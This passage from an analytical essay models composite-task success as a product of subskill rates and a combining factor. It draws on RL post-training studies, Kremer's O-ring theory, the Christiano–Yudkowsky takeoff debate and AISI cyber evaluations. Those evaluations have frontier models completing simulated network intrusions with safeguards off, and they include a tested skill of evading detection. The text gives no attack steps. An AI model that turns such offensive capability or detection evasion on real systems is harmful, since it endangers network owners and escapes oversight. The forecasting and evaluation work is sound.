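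Success rates on composites that included reversing a string, such as turning "run" into "gninnur", usually stayed at zero throughout. The models may have been unable to combine the skills (a missing q), but they may equally have lacked one of them, because spelling a word backwards is itself hard when tokens often contain several letters.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly internally. When they could draw on all the other tasks, their predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average across models. When they could draw only on simple tasks, the error was about 24 points. The researchers call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something their parts lack. That shared element could be a common q. But multiplying subskill success rates without q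 also gives composites lower scores than their parts, so predictions from simple tasks alone might be too high even if there were no bottleneck. The simple tasks predicted the shape of the curves almost as well as the full set did, with an average R² of 0.69 compared with 0.75, so most of the added error was in the curves' overall height.

### Rewarding correct combinations

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model to combine skills it had already learned. They invented 25 functions that alter a string, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model learned what each function did from worked examples. It then had to predict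 the result of applying one function to the output of another, with no definitions in the prompt.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model's accuracy on them was about 90%. Multiplying those rates predicts 81% accuracy on pairs, but the model stayed below 25%, so q was at most 0.31. Its accuracy on chains of three or more was near zero. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, even though none of the functions in the test had appeared in the practised pairs.

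These figures allow a rough test of how the combining cost grows. A chain of k functions has k − 1 joins. If every join succeeds with the same probability j, then

P = p^k · j^(k−1).

If p is 90% for the model trained on pairs, its result for three functions gives j = 0.64 and its result for four gives 0.61. These values are close, as expected if every join uses the same skill. For the model trained only on single functions, j is at most 0.31, so its predicted success rate is at most 7% for three functions and 2% for four. The 90% comes from the model trained on single functions, and the model trained on pairs may have been somewhat less accurate.

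The new skill also carried over to another task, Countdown, in which the goal is to combine given numbers arithmetically to make a target number. A model that knew the basic steps of Countdown, but had practised combining skills only on strings, reached 35% on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. This result gives the combining factor some support from outside the task it was introduced to explain.

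Some failures that seem to come from combining skills are still errors in a single skill. After the model was trained on pairs of functions, 55% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues classified came from getting a single function wrong. If functions failed in a chain only as often as they do alone, such errors should account for about 40% of failures on chains of three or four. The model probably applied functions less reliably to the unusual strings that earlier functions had produced.

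The benefit of practising on pairs depended on the training method. *Rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, raised accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point when used on the same pairs. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found a similar contrast with a Transformer trained on rules for rewriting symbols. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on, but the gains then levelled off. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

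*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this one. Its models could solve single problems in finite-field arithmetic and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Performance didn't improve at all unless earlier training had included some two-part chains. The results may differ because the models earned rewards at different rates. At the upper limit of j = 0.31, a model succeeds with a quarter of pairs, so training has plenty of successes to reinforce, but it succeeds with a chain of five only about once in 190 attempts. If q starts close to zero, reinforcement learning on long chains has almost no successes to reinforce.

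Giving a model many attempts helps to distinguish a small q from a q of zero. A model that solves a problem one time in four will almost certainly solve it at least once in 32 tries, while a model that can't combine the parts won't solve it however many tries it gets. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 512 tries per problem. When a model had first learned the component skills, reinforcement learning produced solutions that the earlier version did not find with more tries. When a model had first memorized examples of the composite task, the earlier version caught up within 32 tries, so reinforcement learning had only made the model produce solutions it could already find more often.

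### What the combining step has to include

The string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, which mathematics problems usually don't. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on each of two mathematical skills, which gives a product of at least 48%. But models that had mastered both skills still almost always failed when a solution had to integrate them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found the opposite in programming. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from near zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations, such as a box that both moves and rotates. The paper's explanation is that a program can join two simulations almost mechanically, while the mathematics problems need a new line of reasoning.

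*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related finding from work that split mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. Reinforcement learning mostly made execution more reliable on problems the model already knew how to solve, and weak planning limited the model on new problems. For new problems, q has to account for choosing the parts as well as connecting them, so there is little reason to expect the value measured on strings to apply.

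Some arrangements of subskills are harder than others, even with the same number of parts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned balanced trees, whose two halves involve similar amounts of work, before deep lopsided ones. At a given depth, they continued to have trouble with trees whose right-hand branch involved more work than the left. A formula that counts only subskills or joins would not account for these differences.

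Practice in combining skills has helped models of several sizes on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on linked sets of three.

| Parameters | Accuracy on sets of three, trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
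| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Scale alone didn't remove the difficulty. The largest model still gained 20 points from practice on pairs, and it did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model under both kinds of training. Scores on standard single problems also rose, so not all of the gain came from better combining. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills didn't necessarily prepare a model for composed tasks. Training that raises q can therefore raise the p's too, so the formula's factors don't always change separately.

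### Subskills that interfere

Subskills can also interfere with one another while a network is learning them. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers of about 10 million parameters on arithmetic and tracked the error in each digit. Someone adding four numbers on paper starts with the units, because each column's carry goes into the next. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer with the units first. On multiplication by a single digit, they learned the outer digits first and then worked towards the middle.

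Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to which patterns are easiest to detect in the training data. The first digit of each input number is correlated with the first digit of the sum. The later digits of the sum look random until the network has some information about the carries, which it gets by learning the higher digits. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, and its error rate on them was about what guessing would give. The same thing happened when they kept the correct answers but didn't penalize errors in the thousands digit during training.

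As with the quiet features, the textbook method was misleading about the subskills, and here the dependencies ran in the opposite direction from the ones it implies. The simplest version of the product model assumes that each subskill improves independently, but accuracy on the lower digits could not.

When networks learned several subskills in parallel, learning one sometimes made them worse at another. A network trained to compare two four-digit numbers first learned to compare the thousands digits, then got worse at this while learning to answer "equal" for identical numbers, and later recovered. Networks trained to sort numbers made mistakes that look like failures to combine subskills. Given 4661 and 4652, a network might return 4651 and 4662, with the final digits swapped. It had learned a good deal about length and digit order but didn't keep the two numbers intact.

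Similar difficulties persisted in larger models, pretrained models and models that wrote out their steps. They were worst when test problems differed slightly from those in training, for example by having more numbers to sort. A q measured on familiar problems may therefore be too high for new ones.

### One fact that unlocks many answers

Combining skills can also fail because the training data don't show how the parts fit together. Suppose someone has accurate maps of two towns, at the same scale and with north at the top, but doesn't know where one town lies relative to the other. They can't use the maps alone to work out the distance from a house in one town to a house in the other. If they measured the distance and direction between one point in each town, they could calculate every such distance.

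Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, works out the mathematics of this for simple networks. The model gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, so that learning "a stands in relation r to b" means making

x_a + r ≈ x_b.

If relation z has the same effect as x followed by y, the network should learn displacements with r_z = r_x + r_y. Each training fact restricts the positions and displacements a little. The theory splits all the possible errors into independent directions, and in a one-layer network the error in the combined rule after training time t is

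δ(t) = Σ aᵢ ζᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt/τ).

Here ζᵢ(0) is the starting error in direction i, aᵢ is how much the rule depends on that direction, λᵢ is how strongly the training facts constrain it, and τ sets the speed of learning. The network learns rules that depend on weakly constrained directions late. If λᵢ is zero, the error in that direction never shrinks, and the network can fit its training facts perfectly without learning the rule.

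A q near zero can thus mean either that the network is still learning or that the facts don't determine the answer. Rydel tested the second case on networks that had learned two separate groups of entities, like the two maps, by asking 80 questions that each involved both groups. The figures are averages over 200 artificial worlds.

| Layers | Correct before the linking fact | Correct 30,000 epochs later, with it | Without it | Median epochs to 72 correct answers |
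|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 0.7 | 24,082 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 3,771 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 2,250 |

Adding one fact took the networks from almost none of the 80 answers correct to almost all, because the answers depended on the same missing distance. Treating them as 80 separate abilities, each with its own chance of being learned, would be badly wrong. The networks still had to train on the new fact thousands of times to make these gains. The theory predicted when each network would reach 72 correct answers from its initial weights, without fitting its learning curve, and the median error was zero epochs.

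Integrating the two groups also disrupted facts the networks had already learned. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, at least one of the 24 original facts became wrong, and all but one of those runs later recovered. If success rates are multiplied, such a loss would appear as a temporary fall in one of the p's just as q was rising.

These were linear networks in worlds where every relation is a fixed displacement. Language models are neither linear nor limited to such relations, and Rydel leaves open whether the theory extends to them. The Transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts fits only part of this account. Its training facts determined the missing answers, but it still failed until the researchers changed how it processed those facts.

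## What the model implies for forecasting abrupt gains

The linear networks that Rydel studied went from getting almost every answer wrong to getting almost every answer right after learning one fact. Performance on a composite task can jump like this either because the model learns a single missing part or because all the parts improve together. A forecaster would have to watch for different things in each case.

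| Route | Before | After | Composite success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subskills improve together | All at 90% | All at 95% | 35% to 60% |
| One missing subskill arrives | Nine at 99%, one at 5% | Nine at 99%, one at 95% | 5% to 87% |

When all the subskills improve together, the size of their improvement limits how much the task's success rate can rise. If every subskill's loss halves, the composite loss halves too, and the success rate goes from P to √P, a gain of at most 25 percentage points (from 25% to 50%). Cutting the losses fourfold can add at most 47 points, and cutting them tenfold at most 70. For the task to go from 5% to 87%, all ten subskills would have to rise from about 73% to 98.6%, a 22-fold cut in loss, so anyone testing the subskills separately would expect the jump.

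If a task requires ten subskills and a model has a 99% success rate on nine of them, its success rate on the whole task is 0.99⁹, or 91%, of its rate on the tenth. If the tenth subskill improves by ten percentage points with each new model, the task improves by about nine. Multiplication doesn't make the gain more abrupt in this case, so a forecaster who expects a jump needs a reason to think that the tenth subskill itself will jump.

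### What one better subskill is worth

Differentiating P = p₁p₂…p_k with respect to one subskill's success rate gives

∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ,

which is the product of all the other rates. With ten subskills at 90%, raising any one of them by a point adds 0.39 points to the composite rate. With nine at 99% and one at 5%, a point on the weak subskill adds 0.91 and a point on any of the others adds 0.05.

P/pᵢ is also the success rate the system would have if someone else did part i perfectly, so a forecaster can estimate it by doing that part for the system. With ten subskills at 90%, doing one part for the system raises success only from 35% to 39%. With one subskill missing, doing that part raises success from 5% to 91%, which shows that the lack of a single ability causes most of the failures. The milestone method's problem with prepared positions applies here too.

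Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied the same formula to firms. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made its O-rings malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of its value that the product is expected to keep after the worker's task. A skill of 95% can mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. In both cases, expected output is proportional to the workers' skills multiplied together, so the formula allows for partial failures, though it assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent.

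Differentiating P/pᵢ with respect to another subskill's rate pⱼ gives P/(pᵢpⱼ), which is positive, so improving one skill raises P more when the others are better. In Kremer's model, firms that already have skilled workers therefore bid the most for more of them, and people of similar skill end up in the same firms. Suppose two firms each have two tasks, and the four available workers have skills of 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%. Pairing workers of equal skill gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, compared with 0.90 for two mixed firms. Small differences in skill also lead to large differences in output. With ten tasks and a third of output going to capital, making every worker 5% more skilled roughly doubles output per worker, partly because more reliable firms use more capital.

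An AI developer has a similar incentive, because fixing the tenth subskill raises overall success more when the other nine are better. We should therefore expect developers to work on a known weakness, but this helps only if someone knows which subskill is missing and how to improve it.

Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, the foolproof job, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. AI systems are cheap to copy and rerun, so a task behaves more like a foolproof job if someone can reliably check the results.

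### Whether weaker versions come first

The case of the missing subskill resembles one side of a long dispute about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive through a small group's breakthrough or through continuous acceleration. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, revived Hanson's gradualist side with new arguments.

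Christiano argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI, so somebody should build a slightly worse version first, and it should already be very useful. Christiano expects weaker systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist, so he is predicting more change early on, not slow progress.

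The best-known argument on Yudkowsky's side is about chimpanzees. Their brains are similar to ours, yet humans became enormously more capable in a short time by evolutionary standards, as if a small ingredient had been missing. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so an easy improvement could go unmade for a long time, whereas AI developers will be trying to make each weaker system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and the two later discussed it with each other.

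Neither side needs the product model, but putting the dispute in its terms shows what they disagree about. A last ability can cause a jump in task performance only if the task requires it and nothing can substitute for it. The ability must also improve quickly, contrary to the premise that subskills improve smoothly, and the other abilities must already be reliable. If the other nine stood at 80% instead of 99%, the same gain in the last ability would raise success on the task from 0.7% to only 13%.

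Christiano's conclusion holds for a task if any one of these conditions fails. However, he needs that to be true of most important tasks, while someone who expects a jump needs all the conditions to hold for only one task that matters enough, such as AI research. Kremer's incentive supports Christiano's conclusion where effort can improve the missing ability, but not where nobody knows how to produce it. The small networks in which a skill appeared between two consecutive saved copies show that an ability can arrive abruptly.

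People can also supply the missing ability for a while. If a system does nine-tenths of a job and a person does the rest, that person can get through about ten times as much work, so the system is valuable long before it can work alone. Once it learns the last tenth, the number of available people no longer limits output. Usefulness could therefore grow gradually, as Christiano expects, and the amount of work done without human involvement could still change abruptly afterwards.

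### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network, a task long enough to test some of this. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, 16 steps over 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 runs.

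If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would require 96.3% success per step, and a 60% rate would require 98.4%. The average number of steps provides another estimate of the same quantity. If a run ends at its first failed step, the expected number of completed steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Model | Average steps completed | Success per step implied by the average | Completion rate implied | Runs completed |
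|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than their averages imply. This could be chance, since a model with a 22% completion rate would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. But the unfinished runs also fit the equal-steps model poorly. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total, and the three complete ones account for 96, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, unfinished runs should average 12 or 13 steps. That expected average can't exceed 15.5 at any success rate, because a run is always at least as likely to stop at an earlier step as at a later one. A hard stretch in the second half of the task would produce this pattern, but seven runs are too few to confirm it.

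An average score is weak evidence of the completion rate unless the steps are equally hard. On a 32-step task, an average of 16 steps could mean that every run stops at the same obstacle and none finish, or that half the runs fail immediately and the rest finish.

A third report, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July, provides more evidence that some steps are harder than others. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, whereas two models with the same constant success rate should stay together throughout. AISI cautions that this kind of result doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for one step or can't sustain a long plan. Carrying the model past the point where it stalls would help distinguish the two. If it then got much further, a single step had been holding it back, and if it soon stalled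 again, the difficulty was probably more general.

The success rate for each step also depends on the token budget. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and models completed more steps when they had more tokens. A model that gets past a step after several failures counts as having succeeded at it.

Whether the first complete run was a jump depends on whether one counts completed runs or steps. Completions rose from zero in ten runs to three in ten, a difference that would arise about one time in ten if both models were equally good and three of the twenty runs succeeded. The rise from zero to six is much harder to attribute to chance. Measured by average steps completed, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview corresponds to halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%. Weaker models' earlier partial successes, which Christiano would expect, were visible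 in the step counts.

Progress on AISI's shorter cyber tasks nevertheless sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete had been doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

### From no solutions to all of them

AISI's next test produced a much clearer jump. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security design review and contained no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

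*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved the simulation, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.

Eleven successes out of eleven imply a true success rate above 76%, with 95% confidence. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate was 25% and it was just unlucky, the composite loss must have fallen at least fivefold between the two models, so halving every subskill's failure rate would not explain the gain.

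The ability to do research is one candidate for a missing subskill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI saw both Astra models carry out original, experimental security research on their own, which it hadn't seen models do before. That would fit the second route to a jump. But AISI noticed this behaviour in the successful runs, so testing the explanation requires measuring the ability separately on other tasks, in both generations of model.

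A setup mistake also complicates the result. According to Mathur, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so part of the task was already done for them. Their success rates therefore apply only to the rest of the task, and the full task may have been harder.

### Predicting a task from its parts

Testing skills separately would have given an ambiguous warning of this jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that each isolate one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% in one category, 100% against 85% in another, and 52% against 51% in evading detection. Multiplying the three scores gives 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a modest gain.

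But a long task may use the same skill many times. If it used each of the first two skills 20 times and didn't require evasion, the same scores would imply success rates of about 1% and 100%. A forecaster therefore can't use the scores to tell a small gain from a jump without knowing how often the task uses each skill. Perfect scores are especially hard to interpret, because thirty successes in thirty attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%. A task that uses such a skill 32 times could then have a success rate anywhere from 4% to 100%.

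In April, harder component tests were a better guide to which models would complete a 32-step attack. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Of these three models, only Mythos Preview finished the attack. Scores on expert-level tasks differed more. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first two models to complete the attack.

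Even these scores can rank models without predicting their success rates. Raising GPT-5.5's 71.4% to the 32nd power gives about one completion in 48,000 attempts, but the model completed 2 of 10. The expert tasks must therefore be much harder than a typical step. A forecaster using the product formula would need component tests that are about as hard as the steps.

Other attempts to predict success on a task from success on its parts have erred in both directions. Results on short prompts overestimated how well image generators would handle long ones, while the milestone method underestimated AI agents on many real tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that competence at subskills doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. It reports that agents satisfy most of the individual constraints on a plan but often fail to produce an acceptable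 plan. The product model predicts this, since an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 constraints would have only a 36% chance of meeting them all. A more troubling finding is that high accuracy on single requests to use a tool doesn't predict success in longer exchanges, where earlier actions affect later ones.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports a similar problem with sequencing. Models often handle individual tasks well but fail when they must put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Irregular therefore tests whole scenarios and records in advance what each step depends on. Such records would also help forecasters, who need to know which steps are required and which have alternatives.

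*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts composite performance without treating each part as pass or fail. In one task, an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and should measure each block several times before choosing. The researchers first test the agent's height estimates separately and record the size of its errors. From these they calculate how well it would do on the tower task if it fully used its abilities, and compare this with its actual performance. A small error in height matters only when two blocks are nearly the same size, which a pass rate for measuring blocks wouldn't capture.

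The researchers interpret a shortfall as a sign that the agent isn't fully using its abilities to pursue the goal. In the product model, the same shortfall would appear as a low q, the chance of combining the parts correctly. A forecaster could use either interpretation, as long as the shortfall stays about the same across tasks.

Small errors in the component rates limit the accuracy of any such forecast. If the true rate for each of 32 steps is 96.3%, the task succeeds 30% of the time. Estimating every rate one percentage point too low gives a forecast of 21%, and one point too high gives 42%. Random errors partly cancel when each step has its own test. With 100 trials per step, the forecast would usually fall between 24% and 37%. A bias shared by all the estimates doesn't cancel. For example, if the steps are easier in isolation than in the middle of a long task, testing them separately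 would make every estimate too high.

Better measurements would make forecasts of a jump's size more reliable than forecasts of its date. Helping a system past its weakest step shows how well it would do if it could do that step itself, but the date depends on the trend in its ability to do that step. Repeated sampling can reveal this trend while success is still very rare, but if the system fails a thousand times in a row, the forecaster learns only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%. An ability that arrives all at once could produce the same run of failures in every model before the first that has it.
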